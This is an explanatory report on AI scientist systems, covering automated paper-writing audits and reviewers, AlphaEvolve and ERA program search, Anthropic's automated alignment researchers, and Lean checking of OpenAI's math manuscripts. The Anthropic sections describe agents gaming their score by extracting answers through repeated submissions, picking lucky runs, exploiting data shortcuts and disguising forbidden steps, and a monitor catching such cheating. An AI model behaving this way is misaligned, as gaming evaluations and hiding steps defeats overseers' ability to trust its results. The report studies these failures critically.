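The same reasoning applies to the match between method and code, where ScientistOne had one failure and AI-Researcher had three. An equally reliable system would do at least this well by luck about 30 percent of the time. These calculations treat the papers as independent, but three attempts at one task may well share a problem, which would make the evidence even weaker.

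The gap in hallucinated references between ScientistOne and DeepScientist is far too large to be due to chance. Neither ScientistOne nor The AI Scientist had any, so they tie for first place on that check. ScientistOne also ties for first on the rule-breaking check. Meng and Pfister say that it "led on all four integrity checks", which is true only if ties count.

### Review scores: 4.5 or 6.6?

The developers also had an automated reviewer, ScholarPeer, rate the papers from 1 to 10. They report the average score for all 15 papers and the average for the strongest of the three papers on each task.

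| System | Average of all papers | Average of the best of three | Papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 0 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 1.9 | 3.0 | 0 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 4.5 | 6.6 | 6 of 15 |

Someone who runs ScientistOne once should expect a score of about 4.5. The higher figure, 6.6, requires three runs and a way to tell which paper is best. ScientistOne gains the most from this selection because its scores vary so much. Its three EPLB papers scored 1, 3 and 8, which average 4, but only the 8 counts towards the 6.6. ScientistOne leads on both measures, but its lead over AI-Researcher grows from 1.1 points to 2.6 when only the best papers count.

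Better solutions don't explain ScientistOne's lead, since it had the best result of the five on Cloudcast and EPLB but came fourth on transaction scheduling. The developers credit the Claim Verifier with preventing contradictions, such as a claim of "sub-millisecond latency" next to a table that shows 7.9 milliseconds. Presentation may also have contributed. The AI Scientist's papers had no figures because the adapted software looked for the experimental summaries in the wrong folder.

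*ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) is also from Google, and five of its six authors worked on ScientistOne. It divides each review among several agents. One agent summarises the submitted paper's claims, others search for related work and missing comparisons, and others ask and answer questions about novelty and soundness. A final agent writes the review. Each review takes about ten minutes and costs $1.20.

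ScholarPeer's scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the human rankings on 1,786 ICLR submissions, which was modest but the highest of the automated reviewers compared. Goyal and colleagues present the program as an aid to authors and referees, not a replacement for them. ScholarPeer judges soundness by comparing a paper's claims with the methods and evidence in the same paper. It does not examine the code, so it could not detect, for example, that STAR's code lacks STAR's algorithm.

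### ScientistTwo: improving on published results

In September 2026, Pfister and colleagues introduced a successor, ScientistTwo, which tries to beat the results of a published machine-learning paper. People still define the problem. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), they supplied problems from published papers, along with the datasets and metrics.

ScientistTwo first lists the weaknesses of the published method and generates ideas for fixing them. It tests the ideas on part of the benchmark and runs the promising ones on all of it. It then runs ablations to find which components of the best idea matter. PaperOrchestra drafts the paper, ScholarPeer reviews it, and another agent runs extra experiments in response to the review. A project takes about two and a half days on average and costs $3,765.

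The team tried to improve on the results of 107 papers from three leading conferences and reports succeeding on 86 of them. The average improvement was 25.2 percent, but a few very large gains pull that figure up, and the median was 7.7 percent. Both figures leave out the 21 failures and rely on numbers that a model extracted from the main results tables in ScientistTwo's own papers.

Some of the smaller gains may be due to selection. ScientistTwo tests up to eight ideas per problem and chooses among the successful ones by their results on the full benchmark. The paper then reports those same results, a problem Luo and colleagues also found in The AI Scientist.

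The ablations are a good check because they can show that the system's own ideas aren't what improved the results. In one project, ScientistTwo proposed a way to detect unfamiliar images and named it Procrustes-DS after two mathematical techniques. The ablations showed that the first technique improved accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points and that the second amounted to a simple sum. The system removed both techniques but kept the name. In another project, a new method beat the published one on five of six measures, but the gain came mostly from general training settings, so ScientistTwo did not count it as a success.

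### Passing the audit after training for it

ScientistTwo's developers ran the ScientistOne audit on its papers. They also gave the system agents that find and repair the faults the audit checks for. The table compares results with and without these agents for papers that started from ICML conference papers.

| Check | Without repair agents | With repair agents |
|---|---|---|
| Scores reproduced | 50 of 50 | 49 of 49 |
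| Papers that broke the rules | 1 of 50 | 0 of 49 |
| Hallucinated references | 19 of 1,840 | 0 of 1,814 |
| Methods that matched the code | 39 of 50 | 49 of 49 |

The repairs are useful. About a fifth of the papers initially described their method wrongly, and the writing agent corrected them after a coding agent compared the descriptions with the code. But because the system now uses the checks to revise its papers, a perfect result is weaker evidence than before. This matters most for the match between method and code, because models both make the repairs and judge the result. It matters less for references, because whether a reference exists doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

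The score check can also miss an overstated improvement. In the example that Pfister and colleagues print, the auditing agent reran the new method and got exactly the same numbers, but it left out the baseline, as instructed. If the baseline was originally run with poor settings, the new method's numbers would still reproduce exactly, but its improvement over the baseline would be too large.

### Who says the papers are good?

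Most of the evidence for the quality of ScientistTwo's papers comes from two automated reviewers. One of them, ScholarPeer, is also part of ScientistTwo's own revision loop, which runs for up to two rounds and stops early if ScholarPeer gives the draft at least 8 out of 10.

The other is the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which played no part in the system's development. Jiang and Ng describe it in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)*. It searches for related work, rates a paper on seven qualities and combines the ratings into one score. They fitted the formula to 150 submissions to ICLR 2025 and tested it on another 147. Its scores correlated with a human referee's at 0.42, while two human referees' scores correlated at 0.41. Matching the agreement between human referees is a low standard because they disagree so often. Like ScholarPeer, the Stanford reviewer reads the paper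 without running the code.

Because only ScholarPeer's comments steer the revisions, the two sets of scores show how much of the improvement carries over to another reviewer:

| Rounds of revision | ScholarPeer rating | Stanford rating | Accepted by the Stanford reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 5.6 | 49.0% |
| One | 6.9 | 5.8 | 73.5% |
| Two | 7.6 | 5.7 | 69.4% |

ScholarPeer's rating rose by 2.4 points, but the Stanford rating rose by only 0.1. The first round seems to have helped, since many more papers crossed the Stanford reviewer's threshold. The second round improved only ScholarPeer's rating.

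The reviewers also disagree about how the papers compare with the human-written originals. The largest group of originals is 64 ICML spotlight papers. ScholarPeer rated these at 6.9 on average and ScientistTwo's papers from the same group at 7.6. The Stanford reviewer rated the originals higher, at 6.1 compared with 5.7 for ScientistTwo's papers. Pfister and colleagues accept that ScientistTwo has not reached spotlight level.

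Nine experienced human reviewers also rated 33 of the papers against accepted human-written ones, on a scale where 3.0 means equal and higher scores favour ScientistTwo. The overall score was 3.0. The reviewers preferred ScientistTwo's choice of baselines and benchmarks (3.5) and slightly preferred the human authors' methods (2.9). These ratings are better evidence of quality than ScholarPeer's 7.5, but they cover only problems on which ScientistTwo had already succeeded.

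## Systems that search for better programs: AlphaEvolve, ERA and automated alignment researchers

Some AI scientist systems produce a program instead of a paper, or something a program has found, such as a way to multiply matrices in fewer steps. People supply the question and an evaluator that scores each candidate program. A language model writes the candidates, building each new round on the best ones from the previous round. ScientistOne and The Agentic Scientist run a similar search, but then write a paper about the result.

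The evaluator checks every attempt without relying on the model's judgement. For this reason, Ding and colleagues count AlphaEvolve among the clearest successes of language-model systems. But a long search will find whatever scores well, including programs nobody wanted, so a high score needs interpreting.

### How the loop works

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the loop in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system:

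1. People write the evaluator and a few simple starting programs.
2. The system picks some of the better programs in its collection, and a language model rewrites them.
3. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it.
4. The higher-scoring programs form the basis of the next round.

In a hypothetical run on a small puzzle, the task is to choose as many numbers as possible from 1 to 14 so that no three are evenly spaced, as 2, 5 and 8 are. The evaluator returns the number of choices, or 0 if it finds an evenly spaced triple.

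| Round | Rule in the program | Numbers chosen | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Keep doubling | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 4 |
| 1 | Widen the gap by one each time | 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 | 0 (1, 4 and 7 are evenly spaced) |
| 1 | Keep doubling, then go through the other numbers and add any that completes no triple | 1, 2, 4, 8, 9, 11 | 6 |
| 2 | Take 1 and 3, then go upwards and add any number that completes no triple | 1, 3, 4, 6, 10, 12, 13 | 7 |
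| 3 | Take 1, then go upwards and add any number that completes no triple | 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 11, 13, 14 | 8 |

Eight is the maximum. The first idea in round 1 sounds plausible but fails, and it wastes almost no effort because the evaluator rejects it at once. The second idea combines a useful rule with doubling, and later rounds keep the rule but drop the doubling.

The smallest well-known version of this loop is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. An agent edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts text that it didn't train on. If the result improves, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it undoes the edit and tries another.

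AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs. It usually evolves programs that search for an answer within a fixed time, say 100 seconds, rather than programs that print one directly. Each program gets the score of the best answer it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates that takes little compute. The programs also tend to specialise, with broad searches doing well early in a run and fine adjustments doing well later.

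### Three things a high score can mean

The puzzle can show all three.

| What the score means | Example | Check that tells |
|---|---|---|
| A real solution | The eight numbers contain no evenly spaced triple | Go through all 56 triples independently |
| A fit to this test only | With numbers up to 20, the round 3 rule still finds eight, although nine are possible | Run the program on new cases that played no part in the search |
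| An exploited flaw in the evaluator | The evaluator forgets to look for repeats, so a program lists the number 1 a thousand times and scores 1,000 | Read the winning program, or score its output with a separately written evaluator |

The round 3 result settles how many numbers one can choose from 1 to 14, but it doesn't support the claim that the rule is best for every range.

Testing on new cases and reading the code also catch different faults. The program that repeats the number 1 would score just as well with numbers up to 20, so new cases scored by the same evaluator would not expose it. Reading the round 3 program would reveal nothing suspicious, because its only fault is that its rule doesn't always find the best answer.

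These systems often overfit the test used to score their programs. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four such systems. Some of the tasks came from programming contests, which have public tests for practice and private ones for the final ranking. The researchers rescored the best programs on the private tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's program had improved on the public test but lost 1,610 rating points on the private one. Another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606 points on the same problem. The rescoring covered only 30 pairs of runs and problems, so the exact rates are uncertain.

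Even a genuine gain may not involve a new idea. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the models' most common edit was adjusting numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise the score. About 30 percent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the run.

### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result, announced in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method needs 64, because each of the 16 entries in the result is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2×2 matrices that uses seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

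Saving one multiplication matters because a large matrix can be divided into a 4×4 grid of blocks, and each block divided the same way, so the saving applies at every level. The number of operations needed to multiply two n×n matrices then grows roughly as $n^{2.7925}$ instead of $n^{2.8074}$.

AlphaEvolve found the method by improving a program that uses numerical optimisation to search for such methods. The final version of the program took 15 rounds of changes to parts such as the optimiser and the starting values. Anyone can check the result by writing out the 48 products algebraically and confirming that they combine into the correct 16 entries. This algebraic identity holds for every pair of matrices, so there is no test set to overfit.

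Mathematicians have since improved the method. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the complex numbers. It also replaced complex numbers with ordinary fractions in AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 one. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) then reduced the other operations in the 4×4 method, mostly additions, from 315 to 204. This version works in any number system that allows division by two. A method with only 47 multiplications, from DeepMind's earlier program AlphaTensor, works only in systems where 1 + 1 = 0, such as binary arithmetic.

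The additions matter because AlphaEvolve's score counted only multiplications. Counting every operation, the standard refinement of Strassen's method needs about $6\,n^{2.8074}$ for large matrices, and the October 2026 version of the new method needs about $7.375\,n^{2.7925}$. The new method is cheaper when

$$n > \left(\frac{7.375}{6}\right)^{1/(2.8074-2.7925)} \approx 10^6,$$

which means matrices with about a million rows. With 315 additional operations, the factor was 10.84 instead of 7.375, and the same calculation gives more than $10^{17}$ rows, far beyond any computer. Dumas and colleagues also give versions that first convert the matrices to another form. Compared with the equivalent version of Strassen's method, the best of these would break even at about 4,500 rows, not counting the conversions. The 48-multiplication record is therefore genuine, but it was a long way from a faster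 program.

When the evaluator measures something practically useful, the benefit is more direct. One of AlphaEvolve's programs made an important calculation in Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which cut training time by 1 percent. Another assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. By May 2025 it had been running for over a year and was recovering an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources, according to Google DeepMind. Such long use in real data centres is a good test of whether the program's gain came only from fitting the original data.

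### AlphaEvolve's other mathematics

The 4×4 case was one of 54 matrix sizes that AlphaEvolve tried, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). It matched the best known method for 38 sizes and improved on it for 14. On more than 50 other open problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in 20 percent. For example, it found an arrangement in 11 dimensions in which 593 equal spheres touch a central one, more than in any previously known arrangement.

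Georgiev and colleagues later reported on 67 problems, including those where AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known result. They say experts using older methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. AlphaEvolve's advantage is scale, since setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average. For one fairly easy inequality, many runs with a cheap model beat the published bound for a few dollars. The system does worse when scores don't rise gradually as candidates get closer to a solution, because the scores then can't guide the search.

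For some of these problems, the team asked for a rule that works for any size and scored each program over a range of sizes. A high score suggests that the rule works in general but doesn't prove it, because the tests cover only some sizes. On a problem about finite geometry, AlphaEvolve proposed a general construction, another Google system proved that it was correct for every size, and a third wrote the proof in Lean.

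Rounding errors can also make an evaluator's results misleading. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* used the system to lower the upper bound on the exponent, the power of $n$ that the best possible method needs. AlphaEvolve rewrote an optimisation program that took about five hours per run on one graphics processor. Such programs round their numbers, so a bound could look slightly better than it was. The researchers therefore converted the final solution to exact fractions and recalculated the bound, rounding each logarithm in the direction that could only make the bound worse.

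### ERA: scientific software

Most scientific software has no exact answer to aim for. For example, a program that forecasts hospital admissions can only be more or less accurate, and it may do well on past data by chance. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which searches for programs of this kind. *Nature* published the work in May 2026.

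The user provides a description of the task, the data and the score to improve. The user can also add research ideas, such as summaries of published methods. A language model writes a program, and the software runs and scores it. To choose which program to rewrite next, ERA gives each program $u$ a priority:

$$\text{priority}(u) = \text{rank}(u) + c\,\frac{1}{|T|}\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V(u)}$$

The rank is higher for programs with better scores, and $|T|$ is the number of programs so far. $V(u)$ counts the program and all its descendants, $N$ is the sum of those counts over all programs, and $c$ is a constant. A program that already has many descendants loses priority, so the search doesn't spend all its time on one early success.

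Aygün and colleagues compared searches of 128 programs with the best of 1,000 independent attempts by the same model. Across five models and two tasks, search scored better in nine of the ten comparisons. These were validation scores, and some differences were too small to matter. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, the flu forecasting error was 84.56 with search and 85.03 with independent attempts.

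The main results come from data kept apart from the search:

| Task | ERA's result | Comparison | Data for the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine single-cell genetic data from different laboratories | 40 of 87 programs beat every published method on the leaderboard | The best scored 14% higher than the best published method | Six datasets that the search didn't use |
| Forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions, 2024–25 | Average error of 26 | 29 for the combined forecast coordinated by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | Weeks after those used to choose each program |
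| Forecast many kinds of time series with one program | Relative error of 0.734 | 1.0 for a simple seasonal forecast | The benchmark's official test data |

The single-cell test was especially careful. ERA used one sample of 20,000 cells to find the best program in each run and another to choose among repeated runs. The researchers scored the programs on the leaderboard's 1.7 million cells only after this selection. The 14 percent figure still slightly overstates the result, because it comes from whichever program did best on the final test. A fairer measure may be how often ERA's versions of published methods beat the originals, which was in eight of nine cases. The top program combined two existing methods, and when the researchers added the same step to the original software by hand, it improved too.

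Even with held-back weeks, the COVID-19 result has a weakness because hospitals correct their figures later. ERA used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025, while the teams it competed against made their forecasts at the time, with the figures then available.

Live forecasts avoid this problem because the outcomes don't exist yet, so the search can't have fitted them. From November 2025, Google submitted weekly forecasts of hospital admissions for flu in every US state, up to four weeks ahead, and it soon added COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. In *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, Dorfman and Brenner (2026) report that Google's forecasts had the best average accuracy over the season for all three diseases. According to Google Research (2026), the biostatistician who runs the public flu and COVID-19 leaderboards is a consultant on the project, but the scores depend on actual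 hospital admissions.

Accurate forecasts don't explain why an outbreak grows, and Aygün and colleagues distinguish improving a predictive program from discovering causes. In one later project, ERA had to propose how the nerve cells of a simulated zebrafish turn moving stripes into swimming. Its models worked on new patterns of stripes, and researchers could compare them with the simulator's rules. Nobody knows those rules for a real animal, so researchers would have to test the models with new experiments.

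### Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic applied the same kind of search to a question about AI safety. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train systems whose work they can't fully judge. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) studies a small version of this problem, in which a weak language model stands in for the human teacher. It examines how well a stronger model can learn from the weak model's imperfect answers.

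The score is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student taught by the weak model} - \text{weak model}}{\text{student taught with correct answers} - \text{weak model}}$$

Suppose the weak model gets 60 percent of questions right and the strong model would get 80 percent after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75 percent after training on the weak model's answers instead, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means that the strong model does no better than the weak model.

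The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two researchers first spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Anthropic then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own sandbox, the researchers' baseline code and a vague starting direction, such as giving training examples different weights. The copies shared findings and code on a forum and sent their predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

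One of their simpler methods trained the student first on the half of the examples where the weak teacher was most confident, and then more gently on all of them. It reached 0.68. The vague directions helped a lot, because without them the copies soon settled on similar ideas. A fixed workflow of planning, coding and testing made the results worse because it stopped the copies from running a small test of an idea before committing to it.

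The comparison with people shows what the search can do with a lot of computing time, but the conditions weren't equal. The copies started from the researchers' work and could ask for a score as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that unlimited scoring made the test set part of the search. The 0.97 is therefore partly a fit to that test.

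Anthropic also tried the two best methods on mathematics and coding tasks that the search had not used. The researchers could adjust the settings but not the methods. The best method reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. It relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were poor for code.

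A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, improved the result by half a point, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic says the trial tested the most effective method, while Wen and colleagues say it tested one of the top methods, with a PGR of 0.78. If Wen and colleagues are right, the method that scored 0.97 has not been tested on the production system. Either way, the methods seem to depend on features of the small models and datasets on which the agents developed them.

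### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the PGR that had nothing to do with weak teachers:

- *Using a shortcut in the data.* In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct. One agent skipped the teacher and told the student to choose that answer.
- *Choosing lucky runs.* An agent trained many models that differed only in their random starting point, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next.
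- *Extracting the answers.* The questions had two possible answers. An agent changed its prediction for one question, left the rest alone and saw whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer.
- *Running the code.* In the coding task, the student had to judge whether a program was correct. An agent ran the programs on tests of its own and used the results.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues had worked hard to prevent such tricks, but none of them had predicted these four. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. With a looser limit, the agents budgeted their submissions and used the same tricks.

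Testing on harder questions of the same kind didn't reliably expose the shortcuts. In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the harder test sets, because the patterns still held there. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend a final test on entirely different datasets. Someone also has to read the method, because it can get perfectly accurate answers by running the code, and those answers are no evidence about learning from a weak teacher.

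### A follow-up with separate tests

Anthropic's next study, in August 2026, has a much stronger set of checks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to reduce in small language models, such as deception and caving in to a user's mistaken belief. The study used different tests for different purposes:

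- Three to five public benchmarks steered the search for each fault.
- A benchmark that the agents never saw helped to choose among the leading methods.
- Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations, tested the chosen method and played no part in selecting it.

The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions, so they couldn't extract answers one at a time. Before each method's code ran, a separate model read it and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. The software also disqualified methods that damaged the trained model's general abilities.

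The best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmarks that steered the search. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on the hidden benchmark, and Petri scores improved in almost every case. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, their methods didn't carry over to other tests, which supports the earlier advice to search on several datasets.

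Cheating became rarer but did not stop. A monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents made their training data imitate a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden step. None of these attempts became a reported method. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal what it plans to do in its written reasoning, but warns that later models may not.

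Luck can also inflate honest results, because the best of about 150 noisy scores will usually be somewhat too high, as Chen and colleagues point out. This affects their comparison with 28 human researchers, in which the best automated methods beat the best human proposals on all seven faults for which people made proposals. The comparison was also uneven, because the people had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

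In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This time Petri was used both to guide the search and to measure the result, so the 65 percent lacks the separate test that makes the small-model results convincing.

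## OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts and proof checking

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check results as an evaluator does in program search, but more strictly. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is a good test of how much such checking can establish, because only some of its manuscripts came with machine-checkable proofs.

The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that day, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the model began training on 28 August and had solved more than 100 problems by 21 September. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, most of them with a single prompt, and the release contains nothing on more than 90 percent of them.

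*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. One manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from a strip of any fixed width. That result took more than the standard procedure, but OpenAI says the model needed about three hours for an average result.

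### The three withdrawn papers

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a formal proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, reports that about 45 percent of the 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not.

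This is weak statistical evidence for the formalised papers, because a single error caused all three withdrawals and a randomly placed error would have had a 55 percent chance of being in a paper without Lean code. The way Lean works is a better reason to trust them.

### How Lean accepts or rejects a proof

Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type, in the sense in which programmers use the word, and a proof as an object of that type. A compiler rejects a program that returns text where it promised a number. In much the same way, Lean rejects an object that doesn't have the type the theorem calls for. The process has four steps:

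1. A person or a model writes the statement as code, usually with definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main library. Mathlib holds more than 270,000 theorems, according to *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, a set of slides by Lean's creator.
2. The author writes a proof script, which is a list of commands such as "split this into two cases" or "rewrite this using that equation".
3. Lean runs the script and assembles a proof term, a complete record of the argument. If a command fails, Lean reports the line and shows what remained to be proved.
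4. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks the finished term against the statement.

In *Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe how a small trusted kernel checks untrusted proof terms. They say this suits AI-written mathematics because only the kernel needs to be right. A model can write millions of lines by methods nobody understands, and the kernel will still reject the proof if a step fails.

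An author can get around this by using the keyword "sorry", which lets an unfinished proof compile with a gap in it, or by adding an axiom that assumes whatever is hard to prove. Both can be detected, because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on. Kernels can also have bugs. Xena mentions a recent soundness bug that might have let Lean accept a false statement. Checking the proof again with a second, independently written kernel is a good safeguard against this, and several such kernels exist.

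### Repairing a proof from error messages

Lean can serve as a verification loop because its error messages show where a model's proof failed. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman gives an example in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). In the start of a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, Lean has underlined line 14 in red, where the proof is supposed to establish that the numerator and denominator of a fraction have no common factor. A model that receives this message can keep the first 13 lines and look for another way to prove line 14.

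The loop can also go wrong. Suppose a model has to prove that $a - b + b = a$ for any two numbers, and writes the statement for Lean's natural numbers, which are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Because these include no negative numbers, Lean defines $2 - 3$ as 0. With $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the left side is then $0 + 3 = 3$ instead of 2, so the statement is false. Lean rejects every attempted proof, and its error message may point to the case where $b$ is larger than $a$.

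The model can now remove the error in two ways. It can switch to the integers, where subtraction works as people expect, and prove the intended statement. Or it can add the condition that $b$ is no larger than $a$ and prove a narrower one. Lean accepts both, so requiring the code to compile doesn't particularly favor the first. It is therefore safer to finalize the statement before the loop starts and let the model change only the proof.

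Mathematicians can now run this kind of loop on their own work. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how anyone who subscribes to a leading AI model can formalise a paper. Authors who do this are well placed to notice if a condition has changed, because they know what they meant to prove.

### A proved statement that is not Goldbach's conjecture

A worse case arises when the flawed statement is true and easy. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built a misleading version of it. The same trick fits into a few lines of Lean:

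```
theorem looks_like_goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : 6 ≤ n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ (p + q) - n = 0 :=
  ⟨3, 3, by norm_num, by norm_num, by omega⟩
```

The first two lines state that for every even number $n \geq 6$ there are primes $p$ and $q$ with $(p + q) - n = 0$. In ordinary arithmetic, this means $p + q = n$. The last line is the entire proof, which sets $p = q = 3$ for every $n$.

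| n | 3 + 3 − n in ordinary arithmetic | 3 + 3 − n in Lean's natural numbers | Do 3 and 3 add up to n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 8 | −2 | 0 | No |
| 20 | −14 | 0 | No |

The proof is valid, but the theorem only requires that $p + q$ be at most $n$. If the statement ended with $p + q = n$, the same proof would fail from 8 onwards.

The misleading version passed all six kernel checks that Karazoupis ran on it. A separate check with ordinary integers covered 999,998 even numbers, and the pair of threes gave the wrong sum for all but one. Extra kernels don't help here, because each one runs the same check on the same statement.

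Trying to prove a theorem can expose a mistake in its statement. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. This version is false because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the mistake comes to light when someone tries to prove it. But a mistake that makes a theorem too easy doesn't block the proof, so a surprisingly short proof of a famous conjecture is a good reason to reread the statement.

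### How much there is to read

The formal statement of the zeta function result is easy to compare with the intended one. Leech and colleagues note that it is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for a trick. Someone outside OpenAI has also replicated the check.

Other statements need definitions that Mathlib doesn't have yet. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Xena reports that the file stating the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain definitions that affect the statement's meaning. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list.

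According to Xena, the strongest evidence that those definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This makes sense because a wrong definition of a sporadic group would probably leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. The proof is weaker evidence that the definitions aren't too broad.

Axiom's code belongs to a library called Tau Ceti. According to TauCetiProject's page for the library, contributions must pass automated tests and can then be reviewed against written rubrics. Contributors can run these reviews on a Claude or Codex subscription. The reviews may catch many bad definitions, but they mean that proof checking, the strongest kind of check, still depends partly on a model's judgement, the weakest kind.

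### When the paper and the code differ

A correct formal theorem may not be the theorem in the paper. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues reported complete Lean certificates for 42 percent of the release, but said nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena counted 290 of OpenAI's theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of these (13 percent), the code does not state the paper's main theorem.

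One of these papers presents a proof, without restrictions, of Lech's conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that dates from 1960. However, the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Xena calls the corollary an impressive achievement in itself and points out that OpenAI never promised more, since it described the code only as accompanying the paper. But a reader who sees a Lean label next to the title could easily assume that Lean had checked the whole result.

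A Lean proof can also use a different argument from the written proof it is meant to check. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) distinguish two tasks that people often confuse. In the first, a model has a correct formal statement and a written proof, and must produce any Lean proof of that statement. In the second, it must translate the whole text faithfully, including its argument. Success at the first task does not show that the written proof is right, because the model may have repaired a faulty step or taken another route. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, because the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

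If the formal statement is right, a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, even if the written argument has errors. A mathematician who wants to reuse the method on another problem also needs the written argument to be correct, and Lean doesn't check that.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem for every case, so none can translate every mathematical text faithfully. A careful reader can still confirm that a particular translation is faithful, just as people can show that a particular program stops.

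### Whether a result is new or interesting

Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but not whether the result is important or new. The results in OpenAI's release are somewhat less likely to be trivial because mathematicians had posed the problems before the model was given them. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the solved problems among the 500 most important in mathematics, though AI models produced that ranking.

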